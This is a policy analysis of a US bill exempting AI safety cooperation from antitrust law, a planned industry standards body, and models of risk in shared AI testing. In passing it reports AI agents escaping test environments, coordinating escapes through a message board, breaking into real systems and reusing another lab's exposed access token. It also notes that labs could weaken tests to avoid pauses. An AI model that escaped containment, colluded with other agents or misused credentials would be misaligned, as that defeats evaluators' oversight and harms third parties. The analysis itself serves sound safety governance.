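Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* in the U.S. Senate on July 23, 2026. Representatives from both parties introduced it in the House. The sponsors present it mainly as a defence against China. A summary of the bill from Schiff's office gives the example of Chinese labs that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's models.

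The bill itself is much broader. It covers six risks, which can arise at any stage of an AI system's life, including testing:

- **Foreign theft or misuse:** China, Russia, Iran or North Korea steals, copies or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security.
- **Weapons:** AI substantially helps someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon.
- **Infrastructure:** AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health.
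- **Loss of oversight:** AI makes it much harder for the people responsible to monitor, contain or shut it down.
- **Self-improvement:** AI improves itself, or helps other AI to do so, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the harms above.
- **Unauthorised access:** AI is open to intruders who could cause one of these harms or who work for one of the four countries.

Escapes from test environments fit this list better than they fit the Frontier Model Forum's information-sharing agreement. "Loss of oversight" expressly includes a reduction in an evaluator's ability to contain a model. A lab could therefore rely on the bill when warning competitors about an escape, although the bill would not require a warning.

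Companies could exchange information or assistance about any of these risks. "Assistance" includes software, hardware, data and staff, so companies could share test environments and testers as well as test questions and results. They would have to act in good faith and only to deal with the risk, though the bill allows an "insubstantial" amount of any other purpose. A company that receives help would also need reasonable internal controls to limit other uses of that help.

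The bill would also let companies agree to delay or limit the release, development, training or testing of AI. They would first have to send the Justice Department a written notice describing the risk and the planned restriction. They wouldn't need approval or have to wait for a reply, and the restriction could last indefinitely. The department would have to keep the notice secret, so the public might never learn that several labs had agreed to stop a test. This secrecy is the weakest part of the bill because it would also make it harder for customers and smaller competitors to challenge an agreement that harmed them.

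### Proof and injunctions

The bill would give companies a defence in court, but it wouldn't stop anyone from suing them. A company would have to prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and only for a permitted purpose. A cautious lawyer might worry about the cost of a trial even with a good chance of winning.

The press release *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) overstates one of the bill's safeguards. It describes an explicit ban on price-fixing, market allocation, monopolisation and boycotts, but in the U.S. Senate text, that list limits only the protection for exchanging information and assistance, not the protection for agreements to delay or limit AI. Companies would still have to prove that such an agreement was exclusively about safety, which should rule out price-fixing. But labs could divide up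 their tests in a way that resembles market allocation, and the list wouldn't prevent them from claiming protection.

The Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop an agreement that violates antitrust law. Acting in good faith would not protect the companies from an injunction if the government showed that the agreement was likely to increase AI security risks overall. In principle, the government could use this rule against labs that concentrated their dangerous tests in one badly secured environment.

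However, the government would still need an antitrust violation before it could act. A shared environment can be badly secured without restricting competition, and the bill would then give the Attorney General no way to stop it. Just Security says the safeguards as a whole make abuse highly unlikely. That seems too optimistic about agreements to limit testing, because those could be secret and indefinite.

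### The bill's progress in Congress

The bill does not appear to have got past committee. Its supporters also tried to use the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported in September that senators had earlier secured a narrow exemption for AI companies in that bill. There is no public sign that the exemption had become law through either bill by early December.

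Banks's press release includes endorsements from Google, the conservative think tank Heritage Foundation, and the AI safety campaign group Encode AI. Google welcomed the chance for companies to work together on standards and benchmarks, so at least one large lab seems to expect the bill to help with testing.

The politics became harder in September, when Anthropic's chief executive called for labs to be allowed to coordinate a slowdown. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports Ferguson's response that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He said this was his personal opinion. A later Law360 headline, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, suggests that the administration thinks the companies want to keep out new competitors.

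Both criticisms concern a coordinated slowdown. The administration has been friendlier to sharing information, and promised in April to help companies coordinate against distillation. The bill's sponsors may have made it harder to pass by combining information sharing with a coordinated slowdown. Congress could protect exchanges of information and assistance now and deal with joint limits on AI separately.

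### Five labs exchange a test set

Suppose five labs share their private biology questions with each other, but each still decides for itself what to build, when to release it and what to charge. A court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, and the exchange would probably not harm competition. Also exchanging scores for unreleased models would carry more legal risk, because a score can reveal how good a competitor's next product is and roughly when to expect it. The labs could reduce that risk by sending the scores to an outside tester who reports only what the other labs need for safety.

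The bill would protect the exchange even if the labs didn't notify the government. But a lab that used the questions to make its model better at commercial biology work would lose its own protection. A lab could also lose it unintentionally by advertising its model's score on the questions, as labs often do with benchmarks. To stay protected, a lab should keep the questions away from its product and marketing teams.

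### Five labs pay for one test environment

Suppose the labs instead build a single secure environment for hacking tests and share the cost. This is a joint research project, a category that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act already addresses. The Act guarantees that courts will judge qualifying projects under the rule of reason, and it can limit damages to the actual loss. Felstead notes that the Act's definition of a joint venture includes experiments, testing prototypes and exchanging research information.

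Just Security doubts that this law helps much with AI safety, because researchers often need to cooperate faster than lawyers can write a formal contract. This is a good objection for urgent warnings, but not for a shared test environment, where the labs would need a contract anyway to settle who pays, who inspects the containment and who is responsible if a model escapes.

The details of the arrangement could still raise antitrust problems. If the five labs refused access to a start-up without a good reason, the start-up could argue that they were shutting out a competitor. If they agreed to add the same surcharge to their prices to recover the cost, they would be fixing prices. They could avoid both problems by admitting any developer that meets a published security standard and letting each lab set its own prices.

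Under the bill, the environment would probably count as "assistance". But the protection for assistance excludes exchanges of cost information, and the labs can hardly share the environment's cost without discussing it. A sensible court would probably allow them to discuss the environment's budget, and ordinary antitrust law may allow it too. It would be better for Congress to say so explicitly. If the labs also promised to run their tests only in this environment, they would be limiting testing and would have to notify the Justice Department.

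### Five labs agree that only one will run a study

Finally, suppose one lab runs a laboratory study of whether all five labs' models help novices with dangerous biology, and the other four promise not to run their own studies. Fewer people would then practise dangerous laboratory skills.

This agreement is the riskiest legally, because competitors are promising not to do something. A plaintiff could call it a limit on output or a way of dividing up a market. The labs could reply that they don't sell the study and that all five get the results. Felstead quotes a judge's view that the rule of reason normally applies when companies become more productive by combining their efforts. That would be a reasonable defence for a joint study, but a much weaker one if the other labs simply stopped testing or agreed to hold back their models until the study was finished. The joint-research law might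 not help either, since it excludes agreements that restrict output.

The bill would protect the promise if the labs notified the Justice Department first and could prove that they made it exclusively to reduce risk. That could be hard to prove, because sharing a study also saves money. If a lab's emails showed that it joined mainly to cut its testing budget, it could lose the protection even if the agreement made everyone safer. The government could also seek an injunction if the agreement restrained competition and seemed likely to increase risk, perhaps because the study was badly designed and nobody else was allowed to check it.

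The labs may not need to promise each other that they won't repeat a joint study. The 2025 laboratory study of novices used models from three competing developers without any special protection from Congress. Once a good joint study exists, each lab can legally decide on its own not to repeat it. A promise would add certainty, but few labs are likely to want to pay for a slow, expensive study that someone else has just done.

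Promises matter more when a lab could gain by breaking them. Felstead considers a scheme in which each lab signs a contract with the same independent auditor, and all the labs pause work on similar models if one lab's model fails a dangerous-capability test. The independent auditor and objective tests would strengthen the argument for judging the scheme under the rule of reason. But one lab's failed test would still keep another lab's product off the market, so a court might treat the scheme as a limit on output. The bill would protect the scheme after notice. It would also protect labs that agreed to give the government more than 30 days to test their models before release.

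Labs that operate in Europe would also have to consider EU competition law, since an American exemption wouldn't bind European authorities. According to a 2023 EU regulation quoted by Felstead, joint research is most likely to bring progress when the companies contribute complementary skills or assets. A bare promise not to test doesn't fit that description, but a shared environment fits it well if one lab is good at building simulated networks and another at containment.

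### Whether lawyers are the real obstacle

Some evidence suggests that antitrust worries prevent cooperation. Just Security reports that employees of leading developers, speaking off the record, often name their lawyers' concerns as a central reason labs don't work together more. It also quotes a 2024 analysis by the Institute for Law & AI, which predicted that cautious legal teams would allow little contact between ordinary employees of rival labs. The Forum's director told Congress about similar caution over distillation. Anthropic asked regulators for guidance on safety cooperation in 2023, before this year's campaign for a slowdown.

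Most of this evidence comes from people who want the law changed, and companies can use legal risk as an excuse not to help a competitor. Encode AI's co-director, who supports the bill, similarly said that companies that can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent".

The labs have also cooperated a good deal since the agencies withdrew their guidelines. They signed the Forum's information-sharing agreement in March 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer. Felstead suggests that the two labs may have tested only public models because they feared regulators. But neither would want a competitor to examine its unreleased models, whatever the law said, so the exchange isn't good evidence of whether fear of regulators limited their cooperation.

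Antitrust law explains little about how AI companies handled the incidents of 2026. OpenAI's leaders didn't understand the agents' message board when they restarted the tests. Anthropic took three days to notify Irregular, its own contractor. Google thought its incidents didn't require disclosure. None of these companies needed an agreement with a competitor to act sooner, so the bill wouldn't have removed whatever held them back.

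Rivalry is a simpler explanation for much of the silence. A lab that admits a containment failure may lose customers or attract regulators, while its competitors get a useful warning. Just Security also accepts that rivalry may play a part. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, go much further and call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. As a judgement on the bill, that is too harsh, because company lawyers have real reasons to worry about joint limits on AI, but a legal defence can't give a lab a reason to help its rivals.

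### An exemption or official guidance

Some antitrust lawyers think the labs already have enough freedom to work together on safety. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that they have more room to do so than the debate suggests, because several existing routes offer different degrees of protection.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published in November, found a similar preference among antitrust experts. The Chamber, a business lobby, asked them how the law should treat competing AI companies that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new abilities. The most common answer was that Congress shouldn't create an exemption but that agency guidance would be useful. Several wanted the agencies to give opinions on specific plans, and one stressed that they had to do so promptly.

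The experts gave good reasons. One pointed out that industries have long used safety as cover for standards that harm competition. Another argued that agencies can change or withdraw guidance more easily than Congress can change a law that new technology has made outdated. The same expert warned that the engineers' case may prevent agencies from accepting safety as a justification for less competition. If so, guidance could clarify what is already legal but couldn't make a joint pause legal.

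The Chamber didn't name the experts or say how many gave each answer, so this is weak evidence of what the profession thinks. It asked only about slowing or coordinating releases, but experts who believe existing law can handle those agreements would presumably say the same about sharing test questions, which restricts competition much less.

The best argument for a statute is that guidance binds only the agencies that issue it, so a state or a private plaintiff could still sue. Congress passed the 2015 cybersecurity act partly because the agencies' statement had left companies unsure. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes a private antitrust suit already filed over an alleged deal to slow AI development. But a plaintiff would find it much harder to show that customers were harmed by a shared test or a containment warning than by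 a slowdown.

The agencies should therefore start with guidance on exchanges of tests, results and warnings. By naming these activities as acceptable, they could reassure company lawyers without waiting for Congress. Joint limits on testing probably need a statute, but a tighter one than the present bill. Felstead has proposed amending the joint-research law to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, through a transparent, time-limited process that is open to review. Other researchers could then object if labs agreed to drop a test that someone ought to repeat.

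## The labs' plan for a joint standards body

On September 15, 2026, while Congress was considering the bill, OpenAI confirmed that it was working with Anthropic and Google to create a standards body for the AI industry. Such a body could set common rules for dangerous tests and for the outside testers that several labs share. According to reports so far, it would not run the tests itself.

### From a federal regulator to a private one

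The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. On July 14, a week before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion, he proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful models before release. Constantin's *Hassabis wants a FINRA-style referee for frontier AI* (2026) reports that it would also be able to slow the industry down if necessary. Hassabis's model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency. He wanted the organisation to have enough money to hire leading experts and pay for large-scale testing, with most of it coming from AI companies, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

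For a while, the government seemed likely to take part. In late July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* suggested that the industry and the administration could soon agree on a regulator like FINRA. But a draft executive order to create one did not win enough support inside the administration, and the White House had effectively shelved it by the end of the summer.

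On September 24, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three labs hoped to launch their own standards body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight. They tentatively plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, according to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*. The Chinese financial news service 财联社 reports in *谷歌、OpenAI、Anthropic据称拟共建“前沿AI标准局”* (2026) that a working group from the three companies has met regularly since July, and that they have approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive. Krishnan is a former venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI until June 2026.

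OpenAI has confirmed the talks, who its partners are and that the idea came from Hassabis. The body's name, the timetable, the lack of government oversight and the approach to Krishnan all rest on unnamed sources. Several outlets have published these details, but they were mostly repeating The Information, so the number of articles adds little to the evidence. The body does not appear to have launched by early December 2026.

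The government may not want to supervise the standards body. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

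### What the body would do

The body would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting safety incidents, and certify outside auditors. Labs and outside testers would still run the tests. This is a much smaller role than Hassabis proposed in July, and Stan notes that the body's enforcement powers remain unclear.

Published descriptions of the plan don't appear to mention rules for test environments, although such rules would do the most to make testing safer. The body could add them to its certification of testers and, before approving a contractor, check for the precautions that Anthropic now requires of its testers. One such inspection, on behalf of all four labs, could have found the open connection at Irregular.

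Rules on reporting incidents could also help if they covered failures during tests and if the reports reached contractors and government institutes, which the Frontier Model Forum's agreement leaves out.

A standards body could also make testing more dangerous. If it required outside tests before every release, testers would probably run powerful models with reduced safeguards more often. A bad rule would affect every lab that followed it. If a common standard had allowed full internet access in hacking tests, as AISI did until July 2026, all certified testers might have run the same risk.

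### Two proposals from 2023

Hassabis wanted a body that could test models and slow the industry down. Researchers had proposed versions of both ideas in papers published in 2023. There is no public evidence that the labs drew on these papers, but the papers explain why labs might need a joint body.

In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (2023), Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues proposed a consortium of AI developers and independent evaluators to coordinate the evaluation of advanced models. It could also help manage labs' policies on which safeguards a model needs as it becomes more capable, and coordinate the response when an evaluation revealed a serious danger. To set it up, they recommended asking interested parties for feedback, doing more research and holding workshops, then writing a final proposal and raising money.

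The consortium was meant to solve three problems. There were too few kinds of evaluators, so they could share the same blind spots. They divided their effort badly, which could leave several teams testing for one danger and nobody testing for another. They also had bad incentives, since an evaluator that depends on a lab for money or access has a reason not to upset it. The labs' current plan could make the first problem worse if certification is too strict or expensive, because fewer kinds of testers might qualify.

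The other paper, *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), dealt with what should happen after a model fails a dangerous-capability test. It proposed five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. Other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work.
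4. Researchers analyse the dangerous capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Developers resume the paused work only once they meet agreed safety thresholds.

The plan addresses a problem that no lab can solve alone. A lab that pauses after its model fails a test loses ground to its competitors, and one of them may soon build a model with the same dangerous ability. In that case, the lab has lost ground without making the world much safer. If all the labs pause, the cautious lab loses less and the danger doesn't reappear elsewhere.

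Alaga and Schuett described four versions. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, they could agree with each other to pause, they could all hire the same auditor and pause if any model failed its tests, or the law could require them to test and pause. Felstead later examined the legality of the shared-auditor version. That version is also the closest to what a standards body could become if it certified auditors and attached consequences to their findings.

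Under coordinated pausing, when a model fails a test, several labs stop work, so all of them would prefer that it pass. A lab could get that result by putting less effort into elicitation, and outsiders would find this hard to notice. An independent auditor would help, but only with enough time and access to bring out the model's full ability.

### Amodei's call for government help

On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the best-known case for cooperation between labs in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because it increasingly helps to build its own successors. The second is the Hugging Face intrusion, which convinced him that a more capable group of agents that behaved equally badly could cause a catastrophe. He worries that within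 6 to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

He proposed three steps. Each lab would first give outside evaluators employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to doing on its own. Labs in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. Lastly, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

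Amodei wants the government's help with the second step. He argues that commercial competition can push labs to take more risks, and that a coordinated slowdown would give them time for safety work while preserving their commercial position and the United States' lead. But some of this coordination could break antitrust law. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that he asked the government to "mediate or at least enable" such coordination, either through a standards body or by issuing waivers.

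The argument is much stronger for limits on speed than for safer testing. A lab loses ground if it slows down alone, but it loses very little if it runs its hacking tests offline. It can also warn competitors about a faulty test environment without making an agreement with them. The labs probably don't need a waiver for either step.

In November Amodei moved towards legislation with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines a possible law with five elements: required risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and a managed pace for frontier AI generally. If Congress set those limits, the labs would have less need to agree on them privately.

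### OpenAI's account

Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, said on September 15 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, citing unnamed sources, reported that the talks had begun before Amodei's essay. Anthropic and Google did not immediately comment on Lehane's account, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

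Lehane said the three companies didn't need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, because companies in other industries already do so. He gave the example of airlines, which can share sensitive information for safety purposes. His view seems to contradict Amodei's, probably because the two men were thinking of different kinds of cooperation. Common test standards carry much less legal risk than an agreement to slow down.

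The labs' joint body would reportedly have no government oversight. American airlines, by contrast, pool much of their safety data through a programme that the Federal Aviation Administration sponsors and takes part in. A non-profit, MITRE, holds the data, and the competing airlines don't control the system.

### The critics' case

The plan's critics think the labs are using safety as a pretext. Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a Canadian AI company that competes with the three labs, wrote that dominant companies were using fear to bend competition rules and dictate terms to everyone else. He called the result "a cartel by another name". FTC chair Andrew Ferguson is also suspicious, because he thinks the regulations the companies want would protect them from new competitors.

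Amodei may also benefit from a slowdown. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with him that commercial pressure makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf questions whether the industry should regulate itself, and thinks Amodei already has too much power. This objection doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere, because someone can honestly believe in a rule and still overlook how much it helps their company.

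A second worry is that large labs would write tests their rivals can't afford. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares this to letting makers of brand-name drugs design the approval process for generics. It predicts that developers of open-source models would suffer in particular. 财联社 reports that analysts worry compliance costs could become another barrier for small labs, which already struggle to pay for computing.

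A rule can have this effect even if it treats everyone alike. Suppose the body required a laboratory study like the one in 2025 before each major release. Google could easily pay for it, while a start-up might have to delay its model for months or give up. A rule requiring developers to be able to withdraw a released model would be even harsher on open-weight developers, because they cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded.

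Not all large companies support the plan either. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly advised Trump against a standards body (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*). His opposition makes the criticism harder to dismiss as coming only from small companies, though Meta has commercial interests too.

Companies have also used safety standards against competitors. In 1980 the makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of the National Electrical Code, a set of safety rules that many American states and cities adopt as law. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where members rejected plastic pipes by 394 votes to 390. A plastic-pipe maker sued, and in *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court ruled against the largest steel-pipe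 producer.

A few people can be enough to turn a standards body against a competitor. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), an executive at a company that made safety devices also helped run the society's committee on boiler safety. The executive helped draft a question to the committee, whose official reply suggested that a competitor's device broke the safety code. The company's salespeople then used the reply to discourage customers from buying the device. The society was a large non-profit with many members from outside the industry, but it didn't prevent this misuse of its committee.

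### How well the labs can answer

The labs' best reply to the charge of pretext is that they first wanted a body with federal oversight, which companies planning to collude would usually prefer to avoid. OpenAI also says it doesn't need a waiver, and it supports the FRONTIER Act, a bill that Yildirim describes as forcing only the top labs to accept independent audits. That burden would fall on OpenAI and its largest competitors.

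The labs may also be acting in their own interest, because official approval would make their agreements harder to challenge in court. But after the break-ins of 2026, a sensible containment standard would be useful even if the companies behind it hoped to gain from it.

The labs could answer the objection about cost by applying the strictest tests only to models above a certain level of ability. Most start-ups would then be exempt, though perhaps not for long, since even open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. A shared test environment could help more. If the standards body, or someone it certified, offered one to any developer for a fee based on revenue, a start-up could meet a demanding standard without building its own.

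The history of collusion is a serious objection to letting three companies decide which models may be released, but a much weaker objection to common rules for containment. The steel-pipe makers and the boiler company both used a standard to keep a competing product from customers. A rule that hacking tests must run offline, with somebody watching, doesn't keep any product off the market and costs small labs little. The labs could start with such rules and leave release decisions to governments.

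### Opening up the talks

Most of these critics aren't asking the labs to stop talking about safety. Gomez agrees that AI needs guardrails, and says the dispute is over who writes them, who takes part and whose interests they protect. Hanley and Rao consider the request for an exemption a ruse, but they still discuss how to structure safety talks until the government takes the lead. Others want governments involved from the start. On September 22, according to Stan, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI.

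Public oversight of the talks would answer much of the criticism. Officials from a competition authority and from CAISI could attend the meetings, and the body could publish its agendas, draft rules and votes. It would have to keep test questions and unfixed flaws secret, but it could safely publish a draft rule about network isolation, for example. Smaller developers and independent testers would also need votes, because an invitation to comment wouldn't stop three companies from approving any rule they liked.

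FINRA is subject to a stronger check, because the Securities and Exchange Commission has to approve most changes to its rules, usually after the public has had a chance to comment. The labs' plan would copy FINRA's self-regulation without a government agency to supervise it. Until Congress or the administration provides one, the standards body could at least let a rejected tester or developer appeal to someone the three labs don't employ.

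It could also build on standards that other organisations help to write. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* supports Appia, a separate effort to turn international standards into open criteria that outside assessors can use. Open criteria would let a small lab see what a test requires before paying for it, and let outsiders object if a requirement seemed designed to exclude someone. The three labs don't appear to have said whether their own standards would be open.

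## When sharing lowers total risk: the cases compared

Sharing tests, testers or environments makes testing safer only if it lowers the total harm that all the labs' testing is likely to cause. A simple model shows when that happens, but it is only illustrative because nobody has measured its inputs.

### The expected harm from testing

Suppose there are N labs, and each does r dangerous test runs a year. Let p be the expected harm from one run, which is the chance that the run goes wrong multiplied by the damage it would then do. Let d be the expected harm from making and holding one lab's dangerous test materials, which somebody could leak or steal. If the labs all work separately, the total expected harm is:

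N × (r × p + d)

If five labs each do 10,000 runs a year, with p at 0.001 and d at 2 on a common scale of harm, each lab's runs contribute 10 and its materials contribute 2, for a total of 60 across the five labs. If the labs instead share one set of materials, its expected harm might be 3 because it is a more attractive target, but it replaces five sets that together contributed 10. The total falls to 53. The labs still have to do all 50,000 runs because each has its own models to test.

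Sharing materials helps more when the materials are the main danger. In a biology question test, the model only writes answers, so a run is fairly harmless, but the answer key could help an attacker. Suppose five labs each add an expected harm of 2 from runs and 10 from materials, for a total of 60. Replacing their separate materials with one shared set, with an expected harm of 15, would cut the total to 25, assuming one organisation holds the only copy. In hacking tests, the runs are the main danger, so sharing the questions does little to reduce the total risk.

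The number of runs also seems to be growing quickly. Anthropic began its cyber tests in February 2025 with 40 challenges, and by July 2026 it had 141,006 runs to search through for break-ins. As the number of runs, r, rises, the harm from materials makes up less of the total.

Labs can reduce the harm from test runs by doing fewer of them or by making each one safer, and there is much more room to make them safer. Even if five labs could all rely on one lab's runs, the number of runs would fall only fivefold. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in six of its 141,006 runs, while agents took unsanctioned actions in ten of AISI's 122, a rate nearly 2,000 times higher. The comparison is rough, since AISI's count includes milder actions and many of Anthropic's runs may have had no internet connection at all. But even if the true difference is a hundred times smaller, it is still nearly twentyfold,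 so the conditions of a test matter more than a fivefold cut in the number of runs.

The formula also assumes that one run going wrong doesn't make the others more dangerous. That was false at OpenAI, where a few agents found a way out and hundreds of others joined them through the message board. Anthropic says each copy of Claude worked alone in the break-ins from Irregular's environment. Labs can keep p from rising with the number of runs by preventing agents in different runs from communicating.

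### One shared fault or five separate ones

Suppose each of the five labs has its own test environment, with a 2% chance each year of a containment fault. The chance that at least one lab is affected in a given year is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. If the labs share one environment of equal quality, that chance falls to 2%, but a fault then affects all five.

The expected number of affected labs is 0.1 whether the five labs use separate environments (5 × 0.02) or share one (a 2% chance of affecting all five). The real chance of a fault may be far higher than 2%, given that tests at OpenAI, Irregular and AISI all went badly wrong within a few months in 2026. But the two averages are equal whatever the chance is, so sharing an environment helps only if it improves containment. If the labs used their combined money and expertise to halve the chance of a fault, the expected number would fall to 0.05.

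Equal averages don't necessarily mean equal harm. A fault that affects five labs could do less than five times the damage, because the labs have only one environment to repair and their models may attack the same target, as several apparently did from Irregular's environment. It could also do more than five times the damage if the models help each other. OpenAI reports a small example from AISI's tests, in which GPT-5.6 Sol reused a GitHub access token that another lab's agent had left exposed. If a fault at all five labs did ten times the damage of a fault at one, the shared environment would need a yearly fault rate as low as 1% for its expected damage to match that of the separate ones.

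Sharing may also help labs find faults sooner, because more people can look for them. Suppose a lab that inspects its environment has a 30% chance each month of finding an existing fault. Alone, it would take 3.3 months on average. Five labs independently inspecting the same environment would take about 1.2 months, so sharing would cut their total exposure by nearly two-thirds even if faults were just as common. The advantage disappears if four of the labs leave the inspection to the fifth. If all five leave it to the contractor, the fault could last longer than it would have in separate environments. Something like this may have happened at Irregular, where the open connection lasted for months.

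### What a second tester adds

Dropping a test removes its risks but makes a lab more likely to miss a dangerous ability. Suppose two testers each miss such an ability 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But if they share the same questions, tools and assumptions, they will tend to miss the same things, so the chance that both miss it stays close to 30%.

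A second test is worth more if it is independent of the first. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous ability, and that releasing it without noticing would cause 100 units of harm. If each tester misses the ability 30% of the time, the expected harm from a missed danger is 3 units with one tester and 0.9 with two independent testers. The second test prevents 2.1 units of expected harm, so it is worth doing if it adds only 1 unit. A near-copy of the first test would also add 1 unit but prevent almost nothing. Labs that want to do fewer dangerous runs should therefore start by dropping near-copies of tests on the same model, and keep the tests that use different methods.

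Gruetzemacher and colleagues reached a similar view in 2023. They worried that uncoordinated evaluators would waste scarce experts' time on unnecessary repetition, but they also wanted independent checks of results because the science was new.

### Partly shared blind spots

Most pairs of testers fall somewhere between fully independent and identical. Reliability engineers have the same problem with backup equipment, because a spare pump is no use if whatever stopped the main pump also stops the spare. Rausand and Lundteigen's *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* describes a widely used way to account for this, the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Beta (β) is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a cause it shares with the other components.

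If each component has a probability Q of failing, the probability of a shared failure is βQ, and the probability that a component fails for its own reasons is (1 − β)Q. For two components, the probability that both fail is roughly:

βQ + [(1 − β)Q]²

To apply this to testers, let Q be the 30% chance of missing a dangerous ability, and suppose half of the misses come from shared blind spots, so β is 0.5. There is then a 15% chance that both testers miss the ability for the same reason and a 2.25% chance that each misses it for its own reasons, for a total of about 17%. Engineers designed the formula as an approximation for rare failures, and an exact calculation gives almost 18%.

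| Share of misses with a common cause (β) | One tester misses | Two testers both miss | Five testers all miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 9% | 0.2% |
| 0.1 | 30% | 10% | 3% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 17% | 15% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |

When β is 0.5, five testers do only slightly better than two, and even a hundred couldn't get below 15%. A lab in that position would gain more from a tester with different methods than from several more who use the same ones.

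The model also covers test environments that are only partly separate. Suppose half of each environment's 2% chance of a fault comes from something all five share, such as a piece of software. The chance that at least one lab is affected is then about 5.9%, and the chance that all five are affected is about 1%. Labs could share such a weakness without knowing it. OpenAI's agents escaped through a package service made by another company, so any lab using that product in the same way would have had the same flaws.

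According to a handbook from the US nuclear regulator, the NRC, the beta-factor model's main simplification is that every component fails whenever a shared cause occurs. Nuclear plants now generally use more detailed models that separate failures of two components from failures of three or more. The NRC still considers the beta-factor model useful when there is little information about shared failures, as is the case in AI testing. But the simplification can exaggerate the danger. For example, models from several labs had access to Irregular's open connection, but they broke into real systems in only a handful of runs.

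Rausand and Lundteigen write that engineers can prevent shared failures by removing the underlying causes or by reducing what the components have in common, such as their design, software, staff and procedures. Removing a cause also prevents failures that affect only one component. For AI labs, this is a reason to share good isolation methods widely while keeping different teams and tests.

Using different suppliers may not be enough to make two tests independent. The NRC warns that equipment from a different manufacturer doesn't necessarily have a different design. In 1998, at the Sequoyah nuclear plant in Tennessee, one kind of backup pump ran on a motor and another on a turbine, but the packing that seals the pump failed in both kinds. Two testing contractors could similarly have different staff and networks but rely on the same public benchmark.

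### How independent separate teams are

Engineers often estimate β with a checklist. For safety equipment, the checklist in one international standard gives values between 0.5% and 10%, depending on the type of component. Those values are probably far too low for teams of people solving a hard problem.

The classic experiment on this comes from software and is reported in Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two universities, working separately, wrote 27 programs from the same specification for a simplified missile-defence system. The researchers then ran every program on a million test cases and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

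The programs were very reliable, and six of them never failed. But in 1,255 of the test cases, at least two programs failed together. If the failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. About half of the faults the researchers found appeared in two or more programs, and in their preliminary analysis, all of these common faults appeared in programs from both universities. For instance, several programmers had made the same mistakes in geometry.

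Two labs that never speak to each other may still overlook the same method of attack because it is hard to think of, which weakens the case for separate testing. Knight and Leveson studied one small problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, so their numbers don't transfer to AI labs. But the programmer with the most real-time experience also made several of the mistakes that others made.

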